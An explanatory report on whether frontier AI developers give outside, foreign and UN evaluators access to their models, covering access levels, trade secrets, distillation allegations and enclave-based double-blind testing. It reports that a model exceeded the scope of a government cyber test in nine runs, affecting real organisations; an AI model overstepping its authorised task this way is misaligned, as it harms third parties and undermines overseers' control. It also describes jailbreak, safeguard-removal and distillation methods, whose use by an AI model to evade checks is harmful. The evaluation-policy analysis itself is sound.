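# Whether frontier AI companies will open their models to foreign and United Nations evaluators

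## Who the evaluators are and what access they ask for

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable yet developed. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train nearly all such models. Frontier evaluations test these models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Developers run many of these tests themselves, but "evaluator" here means a person or organization outside the developer that runs them. Evaluators usually need the developer's permission to access an unreleased model.

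*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes the common kinds of test. Some measure whether a model could help with a chemical weapon or automate a cyberattack. Others look for tendencies such as deception or sabotage, and others try to get past the model's refusals and filters. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps a malicious person with a real task.

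OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that earlier evaluations often treated the model as a chatbot and put questions to it as a user would. Recent tests can be far more elaborate. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 43 times with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

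Governments want such tests before release, when the developer can still act on a warning, such as a finding that the model can plan a biological attack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside results help governments anticipate risks and give them grounds for trusting a company's safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's own findings and supplement its expertise.

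### Kinds of evaluator

The risks a company takes by opening a model depend a good deal on whom the evaluator answers to. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the home government's evaluator is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that has voluntary testing agreements with developers. AISI, the leading example of an allied government's evaluator, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by Hurel and colleagues' count.

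Many of the allied evaluators work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The European Union is an unusual member because it is also a supranational regulator with its own AI law. Its AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tests models but does not enforce the rules.

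A rival state is one that the developer's home government treats as a strategic competitor, mostly China for American developers and the United States for Chinese ones. CAISI, for example, is the home evaluator for OpenAI but a rival state's evaluator for the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think competing governments are unlikely to grant each other deep access and suggest independent auditors as go-betweens. They concede that such access is conceivable, since rivals have inspected each other's missile facilities.

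A United Nations body would answer to both allies and rivals of an AI company's home government. The obvious comparison is with nuclear inspection. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities in person. The paper offers this as evidence that outsiders can examine sensitive technology on site, but it is weaker evidence that an AI company would agree to let them.

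Private testers answer to no government. METR, a non-profit, measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks alone. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. Their weakness is that, as Brundage and colleagues observe, evaluators rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

### Depths of access

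The usual ranking of access levels comes from Casper and colleagues, who adapted it from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, source code and the company's own test results.

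Later writers have used these terms for different kinds of access. Casper and colleagues count retraining as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count retraining on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, and seeing the model's written reasoning as black-box. Brundage and colleagues count seeing the reasoning as grey-box and the retraining as outside-the-box. A company that announces "grey-box access" therefore tells the public little, and it is safer to name what the evaluator gets.

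With **ordinary interface access**, the evaluator types questions, or sends them by program, and reads the answers. This reveals how the product responds to a normal user and which jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its refusals) succeed. It does not reveal the model's full abilities, because the safeguards hide them. No finite number of questions can prove that a failure is absent, and hidden triggers planted in a model are especially easy to miss. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that evaluators should have at least this access because it works on any kind of system and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Those are good reasons to make it the minimum, and the paper does not claim more than that.

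A **safeguards-off version** is a copy of the model with its refusals and filters reduced or removed. When the ordinary version declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, an evaluator cannot tell whether it is unable to or is only refusing. Testing the safeguards-off version mostly settles that question, and gives a better idea of what the model could do for someone who defeated its protections. It doesn't show how hard those protections are to defeat, so an evaluator needs the ordinary version as well. The result still depends on the evaluator's skill, since a clumsy test can miss an ability the model has.

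Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Reading it can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed or held back, though the text may not match the computation that produced the answer. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that models' explanations of their decisions tend to be unfaithful.

Other signals are numerical, such as the probability a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can estimate how likely a rare behaviour is without having to observe it. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer with probability *p* = 1/10,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so an evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can calculate *p* directly by multiplying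 the probabilities of each successive word or fragment in that answer. This works only for answers that the evaluator has thought to check.

Access to a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, can provide evidence that ordinary questioning cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter a user's politics. Questioning can show only that the model did not do so in the cases tested. It would be stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to the user's politics if no classifier could identify those politics from its activations, though methods of this kind are still imperfect.

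**The right to retrain.** Safety training often leaves a harmful ability dormant, and further training on a small number of examples can bring it back. An evaluator allowed to retrain the model can look for such abilities and estimate what a thief, or a customer with the same right, could get the model to do. Failing to find a harmful ability this way is weaker evidence than finding one, because good retraining needs code and settings that a developer may have spent weeks or months refining, and an evaluator without them may have retrained the model badly.

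Full access to a model's weights lets an evaluator calculate which small changes to an input would push the model hardest towards a bad output, and alter the model's internal states directly. Both methods find failures that questioning the model misses. But nobody can yet interpret a large model well enough to guarantee its behaviour, and the weights alone do not show how the company trained the model or plans to deploy it. An evaluator who holds the weights can also copy the model, although much of this analysis can be done while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

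A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, can no longer choose who evaluates it. A rival state's institute can run the model, remove its refusals and retrain it without asking. The institute still has no right to the training data or internal test results, and it could not test the model before release. Publishing weights therefore differs from admitting an evaluator, even though it gives outsiders more of the model than most evaluators see.

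**Internal documents** are more a separate kind of access than a higher level of it. Training records can show what dangerous material a model learned from, and internal test reports can show what the company knew and how it responded. Documents cannot show that the model behaves as they describe, so they are most useful alongside a model to test. Companies sometimes offer a weak substitute for documents. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results, which left METR relying on OpenAI's word.

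Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most evaluators had only the same access as the public. A few government institutes and non-profits had obtained models with safeguards turned off or some of the models' written reasoning. Access to model internals and training data was rare or non-existent.

### Moments of access

An evaluator who tests a model before release can still affect whether and how the company launches it. In answers to a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving early versions of its o3 model to both the American and the British institutes. Private testers also received access. However, the model may change between the test and the launch, and evaluators rarely have much time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues point out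 that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

During a restricted release, only approved organisations can use the model. An evaluator admitted at this stage may influence a wider release, but those organisations may already have been using the model for months. After public release anyone can test the ordinary product, so the company concedes something only if it gives evaluators more than customers get. OpenAI did so when it gave AISI "in-depth access" to test protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, as part of continuing work that it did not tie to any one launch.

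Anthropic gave both AISI and ENISA access to Mythos 5, but the word "access" doesn't show when each agency got the model or which safeguards were in place. AISI tested it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and published its report on 4 August 2026. ENISA got access later, after Brussels had negotiated for it. On 10 September, EU spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency had access and was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the delay from the model's release to selected partners.

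Regnier's statement did not specify ENISA's level of access. If ENISA had the same version as Anthropic's partners, it could learn what those partners might do with the model, and if it was also allowed to retrain the model, it could learn what someone who stole it might do. In either case, ENISA was too late to advise on whether the partners should have had the model in June.

### Stated and revealed willingness

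A company's stated willingness is what it promises or tells an interviewer it would do, while its revealed willingness is what it does when an evaluator asks for a particular model. OpenAI says it works to support a diverse group of outside assessors and helps them publish after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. The Frontier Model Forum endorses outside assessment "where appropriate". Such promises are easy to make, and they let the company decide which assessors are qualified and when assessment is appropriate.

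A company that hands a model to an evaluator has to commit staff time, expose valuable property and accept that the evaluator may find something embarrassing or delay a launch. Doing so is therefore much better evidence of willingness than signing a pledge. Company accounts of past access, such as OpenAI's survey answers about o3, are stronger evidence than a pledge but weaker than the access itself. They come from the company, but they name the evaluator and the model, so the evaluator can contradict them.

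Refusals are informative for the same reason. In September 2026 the trade magazine ITPro carried reports that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. About two weeks later, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might withhold further models from the institute. The companies' general statements about outside testing did not suggest that this would happen.

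A company's conduct still has to be interpreted, since it may refuse access because its home government objects or because an earlier test went wrong. In August 2026, after incidents in outside cyber tests, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The public record is also incomplete. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so an evaluator missing from the record was not necessarily turned away.

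## What a company gains and loses by letting an evaluator in

A developer that admits an outside evaluator gets some expert testing for free, because the evaluator pays its own staff. A government institute can also call on people with classified knowledge of weapons or hacking whom a company would struggle to hire. If an evaluator finds a way past the model's safeguards before release, the developer can fix the weakness before criminals find it. Hurel and colleagues credit outside evaluators with providing accountability, stress-testing and trust. Trust may help the developer sell its model, since a bank or a ministry has more reason to buy one that somebody other than its maker has examined.

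These gains shrink as more evaluators test the same model. If CAISI has already tested whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, a second institute running similar tests will probably find fewer new flaws. But a foreign government can offer access to its market. A company that turns down European Union evaluators, for instance, risks trouble selling in 27 countries. Cooperating can also earn goodwill, a vaguer benefit that may matter when the same government writes its next AI law or picks a supplier.

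But a launch that waits for an evaluator gives competitors time to catch up. The 20 working days in the EU's code of practice are four weeks, though a developer loses less time if outside testing runs alongside its own. The findings can also be embarrassing. When Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of AISI's cyber exercise, the evaluation became a public incident that Anthropic had to investigate. Anthropic presumably preferred to hear about this from AISI rather than from a customer, but would have been more comfortable finding out in private.

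The company's own government may punish it for helping a foreign government, for example by withholding an export licence or a contract. The company may also lose control of what makes the model valuable, whether that is the method used to build it or its abilities.

### Trade secrets

The law protects a trade secret only while its owner also protects it. The American definition, in the U.S. Code (2021), covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including programs and codes, so a model's weights and the method for training them would probably qualify. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners sue in federal court, uses this definition. IPWatchdog's *Definition of a ‘Trade Secret’ Under the DTSA* (2016) predicted that judges would interpret the definition by looking at older cases under the Economic Espionage Act.

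The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* sets three requirements for trade secret protection: the information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret.

China's test is much the same. According to the law firm CMS, Article 10 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law defines a trade secret as commercial information that the public does not know, that has commercial value and that its holder has taken measures to keep confidential. Allen & Gledhill's *China issues new Trade Secret Protection Regulations* explains that regulations that took effect on 1 June 2026 call for "appropriate" measures. CMS adds that the Chinese rules also apply to infringements abroad that disrupt the Chinese market or harm Chinese businesses. A Chinese developer could therefore bring a complaint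 at home about a leak in Washington, although a Chinese ruling would have little power over an American agency.

A company can share secrets with an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, as companies routinely do with suppliers, and still be taking reasonable measures to protect them. For security, Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access and data they need, for a limited time. These limits would also help a company persuade a court that it had guarded its secrets properly.

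A foreign state is an awkward partner for such an agreement. It may be immune from lawsuits, its transparency laws may oblige an agency to release documents, and its intelligence services may ask that agency for copies. Evaluators can also remember secrets after they leave. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets, but a company would find it hard to prove that a former evaluator had used a training method learned during a test.

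A company that willingly gives its training recipe to a rival state could also lose trade secret protection against everyone, including an employee who takes the recipe to a competitor. The state would face few consequences for breaking a promise to keep the recipe secret, so a judge might decide that relying on that promise was not a reasonable measure to protect it. The risk is much smaller with an allied institute that has a good record and an enforceable contract.

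The depth of access also matters. An evaluator who only types questions into a product already on sale learns little that a customer couldn't learn. Most of the legal risk comes from giving evaluators access to internal documents, weights and unreleased models.

### Routes of leakage

Theft of the weights is the worst kind of leak, because the thief gets the whole model and the developer cannot take it back. Safeguards offer little protection after that. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimated that anyone could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in computing. Someone who stole an American model's weights could attempt the same. An evaluator adds to this danger mainly if it holds a copy of the weights or can reach the servers that store them,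 rather than only sending the model questions and reading its answers.

Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights. The distiller writes many prompts that exercise some skill, such as fixing software, records the stronger model's answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The stronger model can also score the weaker model's attempts, and the weaker model learns from the scores. Written reasoning is especially useful because it contains the method as well as the result.

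Developers uncontroversially distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) objects to competitors who use false accounts to distil a model in breach of its terms of service. Trade-secret law is poorly suited to this complaint because the developer sells the same kind of answers to its customers. China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) notes that the latest revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law gives no guidance on distillation.

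An honest evaluation can look a lot like distillation. Finding a rare behaviour can take 30,000 tries, and Lawfare, a site on law and national security, mentions a distillation attack on Google's Gemini that involved only 100,000 queries. An evaluator who reads the model's reasoning also collects the material a distiller would want. But the largest alleged distillation campaigns used millions of exchanges, far more than most tests need. The developer therefore worries less about an institute secretly distilling its model during a test than about the institute passing its transcripts to somebody who trains models.

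**Misuse of a safeguards-off version** doesn't require theft either. A government given such a version to test its hacking ability could use it to break into networks, and a dishonest employee could do the same without the government's knowledge. The developer can stop this by cutting off access, which it cannot do with stolen weights, but whoever asked for attack code keeps any that the model has already written.

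**Test results** can help a rival that has no access to the model. If an institute reports that a model can now carry out a whole cyberattack unaided, competitors learn that the goal is achievable and worth funding. Some evidence suggests they respond quickly to such news. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A leaked pre-release result would give a rival an earlier start. Public results matter less, because the developer usually advertises the same abilities at launch.

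### The distillation allegations

American companies began making detailed public accusations against Chinese competitors in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers, according to the legal site Just Security. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

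In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, that Alibaba had illicitly extracted Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Reuters, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

| Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Abilities reportedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
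| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from October 2026, gives the total as at least 44.8 million exchanges, although the four figures add up to 45.35 million. Anthropic probably rounded its February total down to 16 million, which would explain the difference. SCSP calls all of these numbers allegations by the provider.

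The US government has since backed the companies. In July the White House technology official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help create its own K3 (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against six companies, adding StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's four. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies allege that the six extracted billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting by the end of 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

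The two House committees published their joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and cite federal investigations for the claim that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. They also spent much of their effort on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere. The report makes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity.

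Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not responded to the Chinese state-run *Global Times* when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation.

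The Chinese government replied more fully after the accusations against Moonshot. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the spokesperson said that the American claims had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. MiniMax's alleged switch within 24 hours counters the timing argument, if Anthropic's account is right. The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss, but by making it the spokesperson concedes that distillation across the border is common.

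Some distillation probably took place, but how much it contributed to Chinese models' progress is harder to establish. Anthropic holds technical evidence that outsiders cannot easily check, including account records that it says match particular researchers, and it has used the allegations to argue for export controls it already supported. Benchmark scores do not settle the question. In SCSP's charts, the Chinese frontier trailed the American one by about three points in January 2025 and about nine that November, so the gap widened during the alleged campaigns. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the German broadcaster DW that Moonshot's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

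The allegations weaken one reason for a company to refuse a Chinese state evaluator and strengthen others. If Chinese developers already get millions of answers through false accounts, giving an evaluator ordinary interface access to a released model reveals little more. But the suspicion that Beijing knew about the campaigns makes it hard to treat a Chinese institute as separate from Chinese developers, and an American company that admitted such an institute would have to defend the choice in Washington.

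The September advisory also affects evaluators from friendly countries. It recommends that developers give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. An evaluator who unknowingly received such answers would underestimate the model, so the agencies say developers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any change. That works only if developers can tell these researchers and evaluators apart from distillers.

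### A simple rule

The gains and losses fit into one inequality. A company that cares only about money should grant access if

B + pM > qL + D + rS

Here B is the benefit of the testing, including goodwill. M is the value of the market the company might lose by refusing, and p is the probability of losing it. L is the damage from a leak, and q is the probability that granting access causes one. D is the cost of delay. S is the penalty that the home government might impose, and r is the probability that it does. Embarrassing findings can reduce B, which may be negative for a company that expects to do badly.

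The following figures, in millions of dollars, are invented to show how the rule works. B is 20 and L is 2,000 in every case.

| Evaluator | B + pM | qL | D | rS | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 20 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 | grant |
| Ally, home government objects | 20 | 2 | 5 | 250 | 257 | refuse |
| European Union | 120 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 | grant |
| Rival state | 20 | 100 | 5 | 450 | 555 | refuse |
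| Rival state, leaks impossible | 20 | 0 | 5 | 450 | 455 | refuse |

With the ally, a leak has a probability of 0.1%, so the expected loss from a leak is 0.001 × 2,000 = 2. Adding 5 for delay makes 7, well below the benefit of 20. But if the home government objects and there is, say, a 50% chance of a penalty worth 500, the expected loss rises by 250. That reverses the decision, even though the ally and its security haven't changed.

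The European Union can withhold its market, which adds 100 to what the company gains by granting access. A leak probability of 0.2% and a longer delay together add only 14 to its losses. If the leak probability rose to 5%, the loss would be 110 and the company would still grant access. But with the leak probability at 0.2%, an objection from Washington worth 250 would raise the loss to 264 and outweigh the European market.

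For the rival state's evaluator, the 5% chance of a leak adds an expected loss of 100, and the expected penalty at home adds 450. Perfect technical protection would remove only the 100. Removing only the penalty would still leave a loss of 105 against a gain of 20. On these figures, the company admits the rival's evaluator only if its own government drops the objection and the probability of a leak falls below 0.75%, where qL + D equals 20.

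The least well-supported number here is q, the risk that an assessment leads to a leak. Even if none of the 30 models AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025 had leaked, and each assessment carried the same independent risk, that record would be compatible with a leak rate of nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level. A company that puts the risk at 0.1% is therefore relying much more on its judgement of the institute's staff and security than on statistics.

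### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only harm to the company. Suppose an outside test lowers the probability of a catastrophe costing the world $1 trillion by one in 10,000. The expected saving is $100 million, but the company's accounts may show none of it. A company that cared about the world as much as its own profits would add that $100 million to the left-hand side. It would then admit the rival state's evaluator if the home government had no objection, since 120 is more than 105.

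Concern about catastrophe can also be a reason to refuse. If a leak to the rival had a 1% chance of causing the same $1 trillion disaster, the 5% chance of a leak would add an expected cost of $500 million. A developer that turns an evaluator away may therefore be protecting its profits or may believe that access is dangerous, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone.

The rule also treats a certain loss of $2 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $2 billion as equally bad. If losing $2 billion would bankrupt a company, it may reasonably pay more than $2 million to avoid the risk. Real companies are therefore more cautious than the table suggests, particularly small ones with a single valuable model.

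A company that admits Britain's institute will also find it harder to explain refusing Japan's or Canada's. If it admitted all ten members of the international network on the ally's terms, each would cost 7, but the tenth would probably find much less than the first. Sharing one set of results among the ten would avoid most of that cost, provided they trusted whoever ran the tests.

Access usually comes in degrees. A company can offer an evaluator the ordinary product but withhold the version without safeguards, or let it study the weights on the company's servers. These choices affect both B and q, because an evaluator who sees less of the model can leak less and usually finds less.

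## Ways of giving access that expose less

An evaluator can test a model without holding a copy of it, and companies have good reason to prefer this because copies can leak. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues list this as a case of accidental exposure. The alternatives to handing over a copy differ in where the model runs, who can read the test questions and what the evaluator gets to keep.

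### The two-sided secrecy problem

Evaluators also have information they want to keep private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) says a mutual privacy problem exists when the company wants to hide some information the evaluator needs and the evaluator wants to hide some information the company needs.

The company's secrets include the model's weights, design, training data and safeguards. Even the probabilities the model assigns to the next word can be sensitive, because researchers have used them to work out the width of a model's internal layers.

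The evaluator mainly wants to hide its questions. If they get into a model's training data, a good score may show only that the model was trained on the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be classified, because a list of the points at which a government expects a bomb-maker to get stuck could help someone build a bomb.

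Evaluators may also have reason to hide their test methods. Bucknall and colleagues note that Volkswagen's cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer could change its model's behaviour without such detection, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

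The company rarely needs to see the evaluator's questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to find out is to watch the testing. After the Mythos 5 incident at AISI, that seems reasonable.

### Arrangements without special hardware

Evaluators can test a model on the company's premises, where the company runs it on a computer in a controlled room, ideally with no internet connection. They bring their questions and leave with only the notes or scores that the company agrees to release. Because the weights never leave the premises, this method suits tests that need deep access, such as reading the model's activations.

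The company owns the computer and could record every question typed into it, so a government may forbid its staff to load classified material. The company also has to let foreign officials into its building.

The usual arrangement is **a remote interface with logging**. The model stays on the company's servers, and the evaluator sends questions from its own office and receives only the answers. The company can log the traffic, limit the number of queries, look for signs of distillation and cut the connection.

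However, the company can read every question the evaluator sends. Some developers promise certain customers that they will not store data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. An evaluator also cannot easily tell whether the model it is testing is the one customers will get. Giving each version a unique identifier would help, and need not reveal anything about how the model works.

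**The company can run the evaluator's tests itself.** The evaluator hands over its questions and marking code, and the company's engineers read, approve and run the code, then return the scores or transcripts. No outsider gets access to the model, and the people running the test know how to get its best performance. After the evaluator now called METR audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its methods.

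One objection is that the company sees the test questions and reports its own score. Cryptography can partly address this. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could confirm that a score came from a particular model. But the schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed assume that the company sees the whole test, so they can't be used for classified questions.

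**A trusted third party.** The company sends its model to an intermediary, the evaluator sends its questions, and the intermediary runs the test and reports the result. According to *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, both sides must trust the intermediary to keep the weights private and to make sure the benchmark has not contaminated the model. Bucknall and colleagues think the idea is politically difficult because the company gives up some control. The arrangement also creates another place from which someone could steal the weights.

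With a foreign evaluator, the intermediary's nationality is also a problem. An American host has to obey orders from American authorities, which might include an order to stop the test or hand over the questions. The company would have a similar worry about a host in the evaluator's country, which would have to obey that country's authorities.

### Secure hardware

An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. In a double-blind evaluation, the enclave takes the place of the trusted third party. Trask and colleagues describe roughly these steps:

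1. The company and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off but cannot see inside.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The signature depends on secret numbers burned into the chip, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for it. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to.
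3. The company uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and marking code. Either side may black out secret parts of its code if an automatic check shows that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whomever they chose, and shuts down.

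This replaces trust in one intermediary with trust in several companies. The cloud provider and the chip manufacturer could defeat the protection by working together, and so could a software flaw on its own. Researchers have also broken earlier enclaves with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

Hiding the questions also has drawbacks. A company that never sees the transcripts will find it harder to fix the problems the test found. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two institutes, which each tested several versions of its systems, with findings that helped the company improve its protections. Without transcripts, a company also cannot tell whether an evaluator spent the session collecting attack code.

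Enclaves are also poorly suited to some of the most important tests. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access in its cyber exercise, but weights or questions could escape through any connection out of an enclave. An evaluator could simulate a network inside the enclave instead, though the test would be less realistic and need a bigger machine.

### Pilots of secure hardware

Three sets of trials have used enclaves to evaluate language models, though only the most recent protected real secrets on both sides.

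| Date | Evaluator | Model | Hardware | What was secret | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AISI | GPT-2 | H100 enclave | nothing | 28 minutes, mostly discussion and approval |
| June 2026 | Pour Demain | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | eight H200 chips | nothing in the model, which is open-weight | 33–38% slowdown |
| August 2026 | AVERI, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size unpublished | one H100 chip | weights and questions | slowdown put at under 5% |

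OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, organised the 2024 trial with AISI and Anthropic. Both sides used stand-ins for their secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and AISI supplied five rows of a public set of biology questions. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of the trial's 28 minutes. People spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run. The model's design stayed visible to the evaluator. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial missed the central milestone of protecting assets that were actually confidential.

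OpenMined and Google DeepMind reached that milestone in August 2026. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's own staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's institute then ran private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the prompts or responses, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

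The technical report gives no scores or cost. Its figure of under 5% for the slowdown comes from a 2023 post by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The closest figure to a price is a two-year grant of $10,943,400 that the funder Open Philanthropy recommended for OpenMined's enclave work, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation*. That grant pays for development, so it gives little indication of what one test would cost once the tools exist.

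The August trial also required more trust in Google than the term "double-blind" suggests. Rewriting the code that runs Gemini to use only open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. None of this suggests that Google cheated, but a foreign ministry with classified questions would probably want a different company's cloud and its own means of verification.

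The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was far from the frontier. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated July 2025, so the test came about a year after the model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it. The model also fitted on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues (2026) say that frontier models are growing beyond that size and will need clusters of secure machines. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak information about a model.

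Judging by the June 2026 trial, model size may be the easier problem. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran a model of about 744 billion parameters in an enclave and read its internal signals as it ran. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written by employees of the company that supplied the enclave, explains why this was slow. A graphics chip normally replays a recorded sequence of operations after a single instruction from the main processor. The tool that reads the signals needs the processor to issue those operations one by one, and every message between the two chips has to be encrypted. The enclave added 33–38% to the running time, so a test that would otherwise take a week would take between nine and ten days, which is tolerable. It added only 5–7% when the model was used normally.

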